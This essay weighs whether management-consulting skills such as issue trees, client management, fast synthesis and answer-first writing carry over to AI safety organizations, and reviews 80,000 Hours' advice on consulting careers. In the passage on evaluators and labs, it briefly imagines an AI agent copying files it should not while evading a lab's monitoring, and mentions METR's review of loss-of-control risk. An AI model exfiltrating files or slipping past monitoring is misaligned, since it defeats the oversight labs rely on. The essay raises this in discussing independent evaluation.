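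Using two dates is a simplification. A board could instead repeat the calculation for every year and weight each result by that year's probability. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines several forecasts into a single distribution with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2045. A board could also look for steps that help under most horizons. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, also on the forum, recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures, while accepting that most will work in only some of them. In this example, looking for three good managers now is useful under both horizons, but promising to employ 80 people is not.

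### When the goal is disputed and feedback is scarce

A company can use profit to compare all its branches. An AI safety nonprofit may have no such common measure, because its staff can disagree about what they are trying to achieve. 80,000 Hours points out that a team that expected future digital minds to be the main beneficiaries of its work, for example, would spend money differently from a team that didn't.

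Even people who agree on every figure in the growth example can disagree about the decision. One board member might think a person-year is worth ten times as much if AI arrives in three years, since fewer other people will have had time to do the work. The fast plan is then the better choice if the three-year horizon has a 53% chance, instead of 92%. A consultant can't find the right weight by interviewing more people or improving the spreadsheet, but can help by showing the board how much the decision depends on that weight and letting them debate it.

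Scarce feedback is another problem. 80,000 Hours says AI safety organizations often work on neglected problems with few feedback loops, so it is harder to learn from similar past work. An online shop can try two prices on different customers and know the answer within days, but a policy nonprofit may never find out whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

In the growth example, the most doubtful assumption is that rushed hiring does damage for fifteen years. If the nonprofit repairs the damage after five, so that its 80 staff are fully effective from year six, the fast plan's total over fifteen years rises from 979 to 1,099, almost the same as the gradual plan's 1,102. With equal weights on both horizons, changing this one assumption about management lowers the probability the fast plan needs from 92% to 21%. There seems to be little published evidence on how such nonprofits recover from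 a bad year of hiring.

When a result depends heavily on uncertain facts, learning more can be better than choosing the option with the highest average. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tlevin, made this argument about estimates of the value of donations to help animals. Because the estimates depended so heavily on uncertain facts about the animals, he suggested paying for research into those facts, or waiting for it, before funding the option that looked best.

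McKinsey Quarterly's *Six problem-solving mindsets for very uncertain times* similarly recommends small moves that produce information at a reasonable cost. The nonprofit could hire two managers from outside and watch how their teams do for six months. With a three-year horizon, however, that would take a sixth of the time left.

80,000 Hours says that candidates may have to make arguments in a "probabilistic, transparent, and open-minded way". People in the field call part of this "reasoning transparency", which means showing how you reached a conclusion, how confident you are and what would change your mind. In one comment, Levin calculates how much an employer's matching scheme multiplies a donation. He assumes a single San Franciscan who earns $500,000 and pays a marginal tax rate of 42.53%, and gets a multiplier of 3.48. Because he states these assumptions, a reader who disagrees can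 see which number to change. He also says that he hasn't fully worked through a related case.

Good consultants give much the same advice. Sarrazin warns in the McKinsey interview that branches don't have equal weight "just because they've got equal space on the page". He also complains that people often present a recommendation as the answer when they should call it a likely answer under certain conditions, which suggests that consultants know the principle but don't always follow it.

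They also tend to use probabilities when the stakes can be measured in money. McKinsey Quarterly describes how CSIRO, an Australian research body, decided whether to sue companies over a wireless internet patent. Given the legal costs and the likely payoff, CSIRO estimated that a 10% chance of winning was enough to justify suing, and it eventually got settlements of more than $500 million. An AI safety nonprofit can state a probability of success just as easily, but it will find it much harder to say what success is worth.

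### A neat tree can hide a wrong question

A consultant who works from a hypothesis starts with a question someone has already chosen, and collects evidence that could change the answer. Open-ended judgement is needed earlier, to decide which of many possible questions is worth the next year's work, often before much evidence is available. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of judgement "strategic taste". It depends on context, so it takes time to learn.

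Caleb Watney is building a team at Coefficient Giving to strengthen the institutions that will deal with powerful AI. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he worries that people imagine a single moment when transformative AI arrives, and therefore look for a single solution, such as a technical breakthrough, a landmark law or a treaty with China. A neat issue tree would make this mistake worse.

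A consultant could quickly sort those options into a tree with technical, domestic and international branches, and the tree might well be MECE. If Watney is right, it would still be misleading, because the work consists of many decisions that people have to make as events unfold. A tree built on a bad question can easily be MECE, because MECE tests whether the branches fit the question.

The growth example has the same weakness, because it measures everything in person-years and so assumes that human labour will stay scarce. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If that happened, many of the 40 new staff would soon be doing work that AI could do. It might have been better to ask which jobs will still need people in two years and how much of the $16 million to spend on AI instead, but none of the five branches would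 have led the team to those questions.

Defenders of consulting reply that good consultants challenge the question they are given, and consulting training materials stress this. Conn and McLean put weak problem statements first in their list of common mistakes and warn against "asserting the answer" from past experience. McKinsey Quarterly suggests adding a question mark to every early hypothesis and appointing a team to argue against it. Conn says in McKinsey's *We live in one of the best times in history* that the seven steps work equally well on environmental and social problems.

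The best example of reframing is the Gates Foundation's HIV work in India, which McKinsey Quarterly describes. The conventional approach was to model how the virus spread at known hot spots. Ashok Alexander, who directed the programme, widened the problem to include violence against sex workers. The resulting programme reached more than 600 communities, and McKinsey Quarterly credits it with preventing 600,000 infections. Asking a different question apparently led to a better programme for a social problem with many causes.

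Alexander ran that programme, however, so he could change its scope, whereas a consultant works to a scope the client has already agreed. McKinsey Quarterly concedes that people with very little time or money may have to "deliver a tight, conventional answer". Rank probably matters too, since an analyst usually works on one branch of a tree that someone else drew and may get little practice at rejecting the question.

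All these success stories come from people who teach or sell the method. They chose the cases, and they don't compare consultants with anyone else. The evidence against the method is no stronger. Habiba Islam, who worked at PwC before joining 80,000 Hours, told Agarwalla and colleagues that a busy corporate job leaves little "headspace" for big-picture questions. This is one person's experience, and it concerns time to think more than ability. StrategyU's *Problem solving 101*, by a former McKinsey consultant, describes problem solving at consulting firms as a linear process, but Conn says good teams go back and forth.

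Employers seem to see business reasoning as compatible with their work. Some list consulting as a useful background, and 80,000 Hours considers it especially helpful if the person has worked in small teams or run their own programmes. One of its experts recommends *Good Strategy, Bad Strategy*, a business book, as an example of sharp analysis.

An employer that wanted better evidence could give applicants the 40-to-80 question as a written exercise, without hinting at a flaw, and compare how often former consultants and other applicants asked whether the nonprofit should be hiring at all.

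## Do client management and fast synthesis help inside a small organization?

Much of a consultant's work is client management, which means winning agreement from people who are free to ignore them. Consultants also have to brief clients on subjects they may have known nothing about a week earlier. Both skills should help a chief of staff, who needs decisions from busy colleagues and often has little formal authority over them. The skills carry more risk at an organization that evaluates AI companies, because it must not treat those companies as clients.

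Few former consultants have written about using client management or fast synthesis in AI safety. The closest accounts come from an executive who spent a year advising alongside McKinsey, a former Bain consultant who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a chief of staff there who previously worked for a member of the House of Lords. Most of the other evidence comes from job adverts and career advice.

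### Getting a decision without authority

In *From Operating Executive to Advisor* (2020), a former chief technology officer describes losing the power to say yes or no after becoming an adviser. The executive's team had treated recommendations as decisions, but clients could "nod politely and ignore" them, so the new adviser had to persuade people with evidence and a clear argument.

Suppose a consultant is advising a supermarket chain on whether to close a loss-making warehouse. The consultant has to find out who decides. The operations director commissioned the work, but only the finance director can approve the cost of closing, and the regional manager could quietly delay everything. The consultant and the operations director then agree that the work will cover only this warehouse, leave out drivers' pay, and produce a recommendation by the end of June.

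Before the final meeting, the consultant shows the findings to each of these people separately. The regional manager points out that the figures leave out a penalty for ending the lease early, which is much better to learn now than in front of the board. The findings also show that most of the losses come from an ordering system that the operations director chose. The consultant tells the director privately, a few days before the meeting, and brings the evidence and a possible fix.

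Before such meetings, McKinsey's teams put their slides through three internal critiques and worked out what the executive would probably object to, according to *From Operating Executive to Advisor*.

Each part of this work has a rough equivalent in AI safety:

| Part | With a principal | With a lab, government or funder |
|---|---|---|
| Finding who decides | Learn which decisions the principal wants to keep | Learn whether a lab's safety team can grant access to a model, or whether its lawyers must agree |
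| Agreeing scope | Settle what the chief of staff may decide alone | Settle which models to test, by when, and who may publish what |
| Testing conclusions early | Circulate a proposal before the meeting | Ask the lab to check the facts in a draft |
| Delivering bad news | Tell the principal that a favourite project is failing | Publish an unwelcome result, or tell a funder that a programme didn't work |

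### Working for a principal

The Center for AI Safety wants its chief of staff to raise concerns early, see disagreements through to a resolution and represent the President in partnership and contract talks. Someone who has spent years persuading reluctant executives has already practised most of this.

But a chief of staff needs deeper trust than a consultant does. The Centre for Effective Altruism's long-time chief of staff writes in *“Chief of Staff” models from a long-time Chief of Staff* that the principal has to trust the deputy's judgement about when to act alone and when to ask first. Credibility is easier to lose than to build, so a new chief of staff should be careful while learning the limits. Consultants need credibility too, but they arrive with their firm's reputation, and if they fall out with a manager, they will probably be gone in a few months anyway.

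Some employers give new hires little time to build trust. In May 2026, the recruiter Lavendo advertised a chief-of-staff job at an unnamed company of about 20 people that certifies, audits and insures AI agents (*Chief of Staff, AI Governance (SF)*, 2026). Within 90 days, the chief of staff is expected to stand in for a co-founder at more than half of his meetings. The company wants someone who joined McKinsey, Bain or BCG straight from university and then worked at an early-stage start-up. Applicants must submit their performance ratings from the consulting firm.

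That is unusually strong demand for former consultants, but both co-founders came from McKinsey and may simply like people with their own background. The job also involves a lot of selling to large companies, so it is weak evidence of what a research nonprofit needs.

Consultants who test their conclusions in private previews before a meeting may have to change that habit. In a team of 20, everyone soon knows who has been talking to whom, and the people who hear about a plan last may assume it's already settled. Lavendo's client expects staff to give feedback openly, "not just in 1:1s". 80,000 Hours lists written pre-meeting proposals among the norms that a good operations leader helps to set. Like private previews, a proposal sent to everyone brings out objections before the meeting, but it doesn't leave anyone out. Bad news about one person's work should still go to that person privately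 first.

A consultant who joins the staff also stops being an outsider. The former technology chief thought an adviser could ask questions that people inside a company no longer felt safe asking, but became less able to do so the longer they spent with one client. So consultants lose part of what makes them useful when they take the job. A principal could ask a new chief of staff to write down everything that looks odd during the first month, before it starts to look normal.

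### Labs, governments and funders

Unlike a consulting firm, which works for the company that pays it, an evaluator has to stay independent of the company it assesses. METR relies on donations. It reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. According to its fundraising page, it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free model access and usage from companies whose models it has assessed.

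METR's first Frontier Risk Report shows what there is to negotiate with AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR would disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

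Someone had to persuade four competing companies to accept those terms. Rajiv Dattani, the former McKinsey partner, used to manage METR's relationships with such companies, and his specialities at McKinsey included risk and regulatory management, according to METR.

The consultant's instincts become a problem when the lab reads an evaluator's draft. Suppose it says that the lab's monitoring would miss most attempts by an AI agent to copy files it shouldn't have. The evaluator should correct the sentence if the lab shows that it relies on a misread log, but should leave it unchanged if the lab complains only that it will alarm investors. A consultant could reasonably soften the wording for a client who had already understood the message in private, but the evaluator is writing for people who weren't part of those discussions and will have only the wording to go on.

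Refusing the labs' money doesn't remove this pressure, because a lab that dislikes the findings can refuse access next time. One safeguard would be to have one person negotiate access and another, who doesn't depend on the relationship, approve the conclusions. That is feasible with 40 staff but hard with five. It also helps to publish the advice and how the lab responded, which consulting clients rarely have to allow. METR did this for its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, an openly released model.

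Companies that sell certification are closer to consulting firms. AIUC, the insurance start-up that Dattani co-founded, helps companies that make AI agents win customers' confidence, and hopes to do the same for foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs build (Emergence Capital's jobs page). Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Goldman). METR's rule would exclude a donation from Mann. Client management is clearly useful at a company like AIUC, but so is a willingness to deny a customer certification. A certifier that also insures the agents has some reason to be strict, provided it bears part of the losses.

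Governments are easier to treat as clients. METR gives the European AI Office technical assistance but doesn't assess it, so METR can ask officials what they have to decide and by when, much as a consultant would. A funder also resembles a client because it pays and decides, but it needs to hear about failures to spend its next grant well, so a nonprofit shouldn't manage that relationship mainly to keep the funder happy.

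### Learning a subject in a week

Consultants learn an unfamiliar subject by reading a few good documents and talking to people who know it, then cut what they've learned down to what the client needs.

At an AI policy nonprofit, for example, the principal might have a week to decide whether to support a bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents to the government. On Monday, the chief of staff would read the bill, a summary from each side and a study of incident reporting in aviation, then list the questions the decision depends on.

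The chief of staff spends Tuesday and Wednesday on six calls, with people such as the official who would receive the reports, a lab's lawyer, an air-accident investigator and a critic of the bill. The chief of staff asks each what most people get wrong and who would disagree with them. By the fourth call the answers have started to repeat, except on one point. The lawyer thinks companies would stop recording incidents so that they had nothing to report, and the official doesn't.

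The chief of staff spends Thursday on that disagreement and on Friday writes one page recommending, with about 70% confidence, support for the bill if it protects companies that report promptly. The chief of staff lists the lawyer's worry as the main doubt and explains that evidence that airlines recorded fewer incidents under a similar rule would reverse the recommendation. Before the page goes to the principal, the lawyer and the official check that it represents their views fairly.

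At least one funder has wanted to buy work like this. In *EA needs consultancies* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy suggested hiring someone to interview 5 to 20 people, gather facts and quantify the results to estimate what difference an old grant had made. He also guessed that he could use a strong analyst on loan for two to four months, about twice a year. Hiring one for so short a time wasn't worth it because it would have meant vetting hundreds of applicants and interviewing about ten.

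But Muehlhauser wanted people who already knew effective altruism well. He warned that consultants often can't learn a client's goals in enough detail, and that getting a seemingly minor point wrong can make the whole product useless to the client. His warning is about outside firms. A former consultant on staff can learn those details, but it takes much longer than a week. After six calls, someone may understand how incident reporting works, but they probably won't know that the principal promised an ally last year to oppose bills of this kind.

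AI safety is also a small field, so six experts may all have learned their views from the same few people, and calling all six may yield far fewer than six independent opinions. This is a good reason to include people like the air-accident investigator.

*Zachary Robinson* provides the best first-hand case of a consultant learning a new field. Robinson had worked at Bain and at a start-up, and knew nothing about global health and development, when a friend suggested a research job at Open Philanthropy. He got the job and helped to identify new areas for grants, including air quality in South Asia. He later became the funder's chief of staff, building and leading teams that directed hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. Robinson credits both consulting and the start-up, so it's impossible to tell how much Bain contributed. The profile is also meant to encourage readers to change careers,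 and his first subject at Open Philanthropy was global health, not AI.

AI is making part of this skill less scarce. Bloomberg's *Ex-McKinsey Consultants Are Training AI Models to Replace Them* (October 2025) reported that close to 150 former consultants had taken contracts to train AI models on the industry's entry-level tasks. A model can now do much of Monday's reading in the example. People will probably stay better for longer at getting an official to speak candidly on the phone.

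### What a chief of staff's time is worth

One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading an important hiring round and drafting public communications mattered mostly because they freed the chief executive for more urgent strategic questions. No one seems to have published measurements of how much time chiefs of staff save, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a chief of staff takes over meetings and email that used to take the principal 12 hours a week. The principal now spends 3 hours a week briefing the chief of staff, reading summaries and answering questions. This saves the principal 9 hours a week, or 414 hours over a 46-week working year.

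Whether this is a good use of the chief of staff depends on what else they get done. If freeing the 12 hours takes their whole 45-hour week, the principal's time has to be worth five times as much as theirs to break even (45 ÷ 9). If it takes only 27 hours and they spend the rest on other useful projects, the principal's time only has to be worth three times as much.

Now suppose the chief of staff shortens the page on the incident-reporting bill to "Most experts support it." That is accurate, but it leaves out the lawyer's worry. The principal endorses the bill, hears about the problem from an opponent at a public hearing, and spends 90 hours over the next few months repairing the damage. That one omission uses up ten weeks of gains. The result over a longer period depends on how often this happens:

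| Serious omissions | Hours gained per week | Average hours lost per week | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One every 20 weeks | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One every 10 weeks | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One every 40 weeks, with an hour of checking each week | 8 | 2.25 | 5.75 |

In the last row, the principal spends an hour a week reading the full notes behind one randomly chosen summary. If that cuts omissions from one every 20 weeks to one every 40, it saves more time than it takes. The calculation should count only mistakes the principal wouldn't have made alone, since busy leaders miss things too. It also leaves out damage that extra hours can't repair, such as a lab withdrawing access.

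Consultants get a lot of practice at condensing information for busy executives, and good ones keep any doubt that could reverse the decision. But someone new to AI safety may not recognize which doubts those are, so a new chief of staff could start with longer notes and shorten them after learning what the principal wants to know.

### Slides, memos and putting the answer first

Most complaints about consultants' habits come from advisers and employers, who don't describe specific cases. Some may be just stereotypes. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, with more than 20 years in public health, recalled several people in the field saying that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public-health staff constantly have to handle new problems with too little information. People in AI safety could be just as wrong about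 consultants.

The best-known complaint is about slides. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2019 that "100 slide powerpoints and management speak are not popular" at most of the organizations it recommended. Muehlhauser worried that new consultancies might charge a lot for generic advice and "sharp-looking slide decks". 80,000 Hours knew these employers well, so it was probably right about their tastes. But neither source describes a former consultant whose slides caused trouble at work, and Muehlhauser's concern was about outside firms rather than staff.

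Consultants can reply that they can write too. Minto developed her pyramid while editing written reports, and the former technology chief found that clear writing became much more valuable in advisory work once the pandemic stopped in-person meetings. Some AI employers want slides anyway, as Anthropic did for its strategy job in the commercial office.

A better reason to prefer memos is that slides make it easy to skip a step in an argument. A slide can list "hiring is slow", "managers are overloaded" and "pause the fellowship". In a memo, the writer has to explain why overloaded managers are a reason to pause the fellowship instead of cancelling some meetings. A former consultant can learn to do this fairly quickly if someone points out the gaps.

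Answer-first writing, which puts the recommendation before the reasons, can be compatible with reasoning transparency. A writer can give the answer, the level of confidence and the main doubt in the first paragraph, as the chief of staff did with the incident-reporting bill. But a consultant who arranges everything to support the answer may leave out the evidence against it.

In his essay, Muehlhauser urges more people to start consultancies that do research for effective altruist organizations. He also lists ways this could fail and admits, as few consultants would in a report to a client, that he has spent less time on objections than he sometimes does.

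The first-hand evidence is mixed. Robinson, whose earlier workplaces included Bain, says he had never before worked with people who questioned so thoroughly whether they were doing the right thing. But the former technology chief found McKinsey's people "intellectually honest about what they do not know". Both writers had reason to be polite about the organizations they were praising. A clash between the two ways of writing is plausible, but so far people have asserted it more than documented it.

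### From advice to ownership

There is better evidence that advising and running things are different jobs. *From Operating Executive to Advisor* describes an executive's work as gathering information, deciding, telling people and living with the consequences. An adviser gathers information and then has to persuade someone else to do the rest. The writer moved from running things to advising, the reverse of a consultant joining a nonprofit, but the difference between the jobs is the same.

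Suppose a consultant recommends a new hiring process to a nonprofit in May and leaves in June. By November, the nonprofit has rejected an excellent candidate because of the process, and two managers have stopped using it. The consultant may never hear about this. A COO who made the same recommendation has to decide whether to change the process, insist on it or admit it was a mistake, and then keep working with the two managers.

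Employers worry about whether consulting skills carry over to a small organization. Lavendo warns that the chief-of-staff job will frustrate anyone who wants to "advise without owning outcomes". Its client requires a background at one of the three big strategy firms, but also start-up experience. The warning reflects the company's fears and is not evidence that any former consultant has let it down.

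Consultants would object that plenty of their work goes beyond advice. Armstrong (2026), in *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, calls getting a company to carry out recommended changes "a contact sport that only humans can play". An engagement manager is also responsible for delivering a project on time with a team that may be struggling, though not for what happens to the client two years later.

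Before going back to running things, the former technology chief expected to be a better executive, more careful to explain decisions and less reliant on a job title. This was only a prediction, but it suggests that advising could be good training for someone who has already been responsible for results, which most junior consultants haven't. An interviewer could ask candidates about a decision of theirs that went wrong and what they did about it over the following year.

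### Large-company methods and missing support staff

In 2019, 80,000 Hours also argued that most consulting analysts learn to improve the systems of large organizations, while the employers it recommended, mostly with fewer than 50 staff, needed people to set up basic systems and run them. This difference is real and it matters, but 80,000 Hours gave no example of a consultant who failed because of it.

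Suppose each employee asks the operations team two questions a month and each question takes ten minutes to answer. A ticketing system with a good set of standard answers would take 40 hours to build and deal with 60% of the questions.

| Staff | Time spent on questions each month | Time saved each month | Months to recover the 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 hours | 2 hours | 20 |
| 25 | 8.3 hours | 5 hours | 8 |
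| 100 | 33 hours | 20 hours | 2 |

An organization with ten staff will probably change so much within 20 months that a new system will be out of date before its benefits outweigh the work of building it. With 100 staff, it would be foolish not to build one. A consultant used to large companies may build it too early, while someone who has only worked in tiny teams may build it too late.

A consultant's habits become more useful as an organization grows. 80,000 Hours now wants operations leaders who enjoy building systems that can handle ten questions or a thousand. A nonprofit that expects to grow from 25 staff to 100 within two years should probably build a ticketing system now, even though it would take eight months to break even at the current size.

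Small organizations also offer their staff less support. A BCG consultant told Agarwalla and colleagues that four weeks of training came before the first project, and a McKinsey consultant said that some firms spend five-figure sums on a person's continuing education. By contrast, 80,000 Hours warns that even senior hires at AI safety organizations may sometimes have to do administrative work. The chief of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism treats this as normal, and cites a managing director copy-editing the chief executive's opinion article.

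These sources document the lack of support, but not how former consultants cope with it. That probably depends heavily on their rank at the consulting firm. A former analyst, used to checking spreadsheets late at night, may barely notice the change, while a former partner may not have booked a flight or formatted a document in ten years.

Some organizations with few support staff have the money to hire more. The Center for AI Safety, with about 25 employees, offers its chief of staff $220,000 to $345,000 a year, and LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, offers $130,000 to $250,000 for a similar post. Organizations that can pay these salaries could often afford an assistant too, so a candidate who works much better with one should ask before accepting.

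## What has 80,000 Hours advised about consulting, and do its arguments hold?

In 2015, 80,000 Hours recommended management consulting to graduates who wanted to do good with their careers but weren't sure how. In 2019, it told similar graduates that they could probably find a better first job. In 2026, it listed senior consulting experience as useful for running AI safety organizations. The 2019 and 2026 advice is compatible because the 2019 article is mainly for people choosing a first job, while the 2026 review is mainly for people with years of experience.

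80,000 Hours relied on interviews, books about the consulting industry and its impressions of people it had advised. It never followed a group of consultants and compared them with similar people who took other jobs. The 2015 and 2019 advice also covers several causes, not only AI safety.

### Keeping options open in 2015

Consulting's main attraction in 2015 was flexible career capital. A graduate could learn general skills, see several industries and leave after two or three years for business school, government, a start-up or a company's strategy team. The pay also suited people who planned to "earn to give", or take a high-paying job to donate much of the income.

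Even then, 80,000 Hours attached conditions to the recommendation. *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)* suggested consulting for people with strong academic records, uncertain long-term plans and no high-impact alternative available. It advised people who wanted to earn to give to consider consulting only if they were a poor fit for quantitative trading or founding a technology company.

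80,000 Hours put acceptance rates at top firms at 1–3%, citing a 2011 industry guide. According to the guide, top firms received 10,000 CVs a year for entry-level jobs and hired 100 to 250 people "even before the recession", so the numbers are nearly two decades old. They are also averages over all applicants, and a strong candidate's chances are much better. About 15% of Harvard's 2014 graduating class took consulting jobs of some kind. Still, a consultant told 80,000 Hours that even very well-qualified applicants could hardly be more than 50% confident of joining a top strategy firm.

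People who got into consulting could expect 60-hour weeks. About 10% would make partner, according to 80,000 Hours' *New in-depth profile on management consulting* (2015), which credits the research to Nick Beckstead. Of the people 80,000 Hours had coached who went into consulting, about a quarter enjoyed it, a quarter found it stressful and unpleasant, and the rest found it a good experience with significant difficulties.

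The 2015 report gives McKinsey alumni a 1 in 690 chance of becoming chief executive of a public company worth at least $2 billion, the best odds of any firm in a 2008 newspaper survey. This figure is misleading because the newspaper divided McKinsey's 11,000 current staff by the 16 chief executives who had once worked there. Most people who have worked at McKinsey have left, so the total is much larger than 11,000 and the chance is much smaller. The skills needed to run a company of that size also may not be the ones a nonprofit with 40 staff needs.

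80,000 Hours was open about how little evidence it had. Its main sources were one interview with an analyst at a top strategy firm, the industry guide and a history of McKinsey.

### The retraction

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours thought it had promoted consulting too much. Its *Our mistakes* explains that some of its most engaged readers were choosing consulting, even though consulting was rarely the best start for someone focused on the problems the organization considered most pressing. 80,000 Hours blamed its career guide, which overemphasized flexibility, and a web page that ranked consulting and technology entrepreneurship above other careers.

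80,000 Hours came to distinguish flexible career capital, which is useful in many careers, from narrow career capital, which is useful in a few. A graduate who has already decided to work on AI safety needs less flexibility. Two years learning which policy proposals are technically feasible, and who works on them, will probably help more than two years learning about retail and banking.

80,000 Hours planned to publish a correction in January 2018 but was short of writing time. It drafted two major articles that year and published neither, so the old advice stayed online and continued to misrepresent its views.

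In 2019, Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, corrected the organization's earlier advice in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*. He still considered consulting a good source of career capital, but guessed that someone who could get an offer from a top firm had a "65%+ chance" of finding something better by searching more widely.

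His suggestions included research jobs at think tanks, work in congressional offices, graduate study in economics or machine learning, jobs at promising start-ups or top nonprofits, and non-technical jobs at leading AI companies. He added that the average job in most of these categories would be worse than an offer from McKinsey, BCG or Bain, so the advice depends on the graduate getting a better-than-average one.

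Todd didn't explain where the 65% came from. Elsewhere in the article, he guessed that consulting was the best option for perhaps 10% of the kind of people who might get in. Both guesses could be right if 90% have a better option but only 65% or so would find it.

### Should a graduate turn down an offer?

A 65% chance of finding a better job isn't always enough reason to turn down an offer. Consulting firms make offers around September, but most other employers and graduate schools decide between December and February. If the firm needs an answer in the autumn, declining may mean giving up a certain job for an uncertain one.

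Suppose the consulting job is worth 100 points to a graduate's career, a better job is worth 120, and the fallback job if the search fails is worth 70. A graduate who turns down the offer has a 65% chance of gaining 20 points and a 35% chance of losing 30. Weighted by these chances, the gain is 13 points and the loss is 10.5, so the graduate should narrowly prefer to keep looking. If the fallback job were worth only 50, the weighted loss would be 17.5 points and the graduate should accept the offer. At these odds, refusing is better if the possible loss is less than about 1.9 times the possible gain (0.65 ÷ 0.35).

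A graduate who can delay the decision should search in either case, because searching takes only time. Todd recommended testing alternatives before the final year of university, for example through a policy internship. He also thought a consulting internship could be worthwhile for people who didn't want to be consultants, since it would help them get other jobs.

The article makes an exception that matters for AI safety organizations, as Todd thought consulting was most useful for practical "do-er" types who wanted to work in operations management or government. He still considered operations at a good technology start-up a more direct route, but his doubts about consulting were much stronger for people who wanted to do research. He also favoured consulting more in Europe, where there were fewer good start-up jobs, and for anyone likely to be a star at the firm.

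### Consulting against a good nonprofit job

To support his case, Todd compared strategy consulting with working on an important problem at a good nonprofit. He chose consulting because he thought it offered the best career capital of any prestigious corporate job. He chose nonprofits because people often think they offer the worst career capital of the options he favoured. If the nonprofit did at least as well as consulting, AI companies and graduate schools should too.

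| | Consulting | A good nonprofit | Todd's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Able colleagues, and alumni in many industries | Possible mentors and collaborators in the field | No clear advantage for consulting |
| Knowledge | Whichever industries the projects cover | The problem the person wants to work on | Relevant knowledge is more useful |
| Skills | Communication, problem solving, formal training | Earlier management, work on small systems | Consulting is good, but less useful than people suppose |
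| Savings | High pay | Usually lower pay | Consulting clearly wins |
| Credentials | A globally known name | Proof of relevant skill and motivation | Relevant experience often impresses more |

The nonprofit in this comparison is atypical. Todd warned against poorly managed nonprofits, and a new graduate may struggle to identify them.

His argument about networks is convincing for AI safety, where employers rely heavily on referrals. Richard Ngo, who works in AI safety, gave a partial reply in *The career and the community* (2019). Ngo thought that once someone knows enough people in effective altruism to be introduced to most of the rest, meeting more of them is less valuable, and contacts outside the movement are worth more because the movement doesn't already have them. Those outside contacts help the movement, but not a consultant who has no contacts in the field yet.

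On knowledge, Todd mentioned former consultants who had learned about merger law, sewage companies and IT at Japanese banks. He conceded that outside expertise can be valuable when nobody else in a field has it. For example, Rajiv Dattani's knowledge of insurance became useful when he co-founded a company that insures AI agents. But new analysts have little control over which industry they learn about, and can't easily predict which will matter to AI safety years later.

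The skills comparison is closer. Todd pointed out that consultants rarely manage anyone for some years, whereas junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers early on. People learn management mainly by doing it, but supervising a freelance designer doesn't teach someone how to set salaries or dismiss an employee. Todd acknowledged that consulting firms spend far more on training and mentoring and have had decades to improve them. A graduate who starts managing early under a bad manager may pick up bad habits. Before accepting a nonprofit job, it is worth asking who the manager would be, how many people they have managed and how often they give feedback.

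Consultants can save more, but the advantage is smaller than the difference in salaries suggests. Todd reported that consultants often saved less than they had hoped because their colleagues earned and spent a lot. By 2022, salaries at effective altruist organizations were rising and already quite high, especially at those concerned with the long-term future, according to Agarwalla and colleagues. Savings can still pay for a long job search like Jim Chapman's, which took about 740 hours.

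Todd argues that employers learn little new from a McKinsey credential, because anyone who can get a job there can probably already prove their ability in other ways, such as with their academic record. This argument is more persuasive for a Harvard graduate than for someone from a university the employer has never heard of. Todd also thought that a year at GovAI, which was then part of Oxford University, might impress AI policy employers more than a year at a company.

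### Former advisees and Lewis Bollard

Todd also drew on seven years of watching advisees' careers. Several had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to work he considered directly useful. Most didn't seem to have better skills or more senior positions than people who had done such work all along. Some of those who had never left had raised millions of dollars for charity, founded new fields or joined the start-up programme Y Combinator.

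This comparison has no control group. People who know at 22 which problem they want to work on may do well whatever their first job is, and those who choose consulting may be the ones who are less sure. Todd also picked out the most impressive people who had stayed, which makes that group look better. But he concluded only that it wasn't clear whether the corporate jobs had left people better or worse off.

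80,000 Hours also had trouble judging what its advisees would have done without its advice. In 2019, it learned that Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at what is now Coefficient Giving, had questioned some of the people whose career changes it counted among its greatest successes. Some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that its 2018 evaluation had overstated its effect on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two. The error concerned 80,000 Hours' own influence, but judging the effect of consulting also involves guessing how someone's career would have gone without one particular step.

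The main named example in the 2019 article is Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare and had spent a year at Bain as an associate consultant. Bollard told 80,000 Hours that the job was "a sort of a cop out", because he wasn't yet ready to work on animal advocacy full time. He was also looking for work in a very weak economy and was excited just to have a job in New York. He didn't believe he had gained many useful skills, and had mostly learned about particular business sectors.

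Bollard had said something similar on 80,000 Hours' podcast, in Wiblin's *#8 – Lewis Bollard on ending factory farming as soon as possible* (2017). He said consulting hadn't been essential in his case, and advised graduates who were sure they wanted to help animals to join an advocacy group straight away, partly because they would find out sooner whether their work was having any effect. Wiblin disclosed that Bollard's employer was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest donors, but this is unlikely to have affected Bollard's opinion of Bain.

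Bollard's account is frank, but it covers one year in an entry-level job. He then went to law school and worked for the Humane Society, and his job at Open Philanthropy was choosing grants rather than running an organization. He also told 80,000 Hours that people who want to manage at a nonprofit can learn "some really useful skills" in consulting. That remark is more relevant to operations jobs in AI safety than his account of his own career is. Zachary Robinson, who also went from Bain to Open Philanthropy, says consulting helped prepare him.

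### The consultants' reply

*EA Career Advice on Management Consulting*, a 2022 series of posts from the Effective Altruism and Consulting Network (now Consultants for Impact), gives consultants' own view. Agarwalla and colleagues accept much of Todd's case, refer readers to the 2019 article and take most of their list of alternatives from it. But they put more weight on what consultants learn and on the jobs open to those who stay longer.

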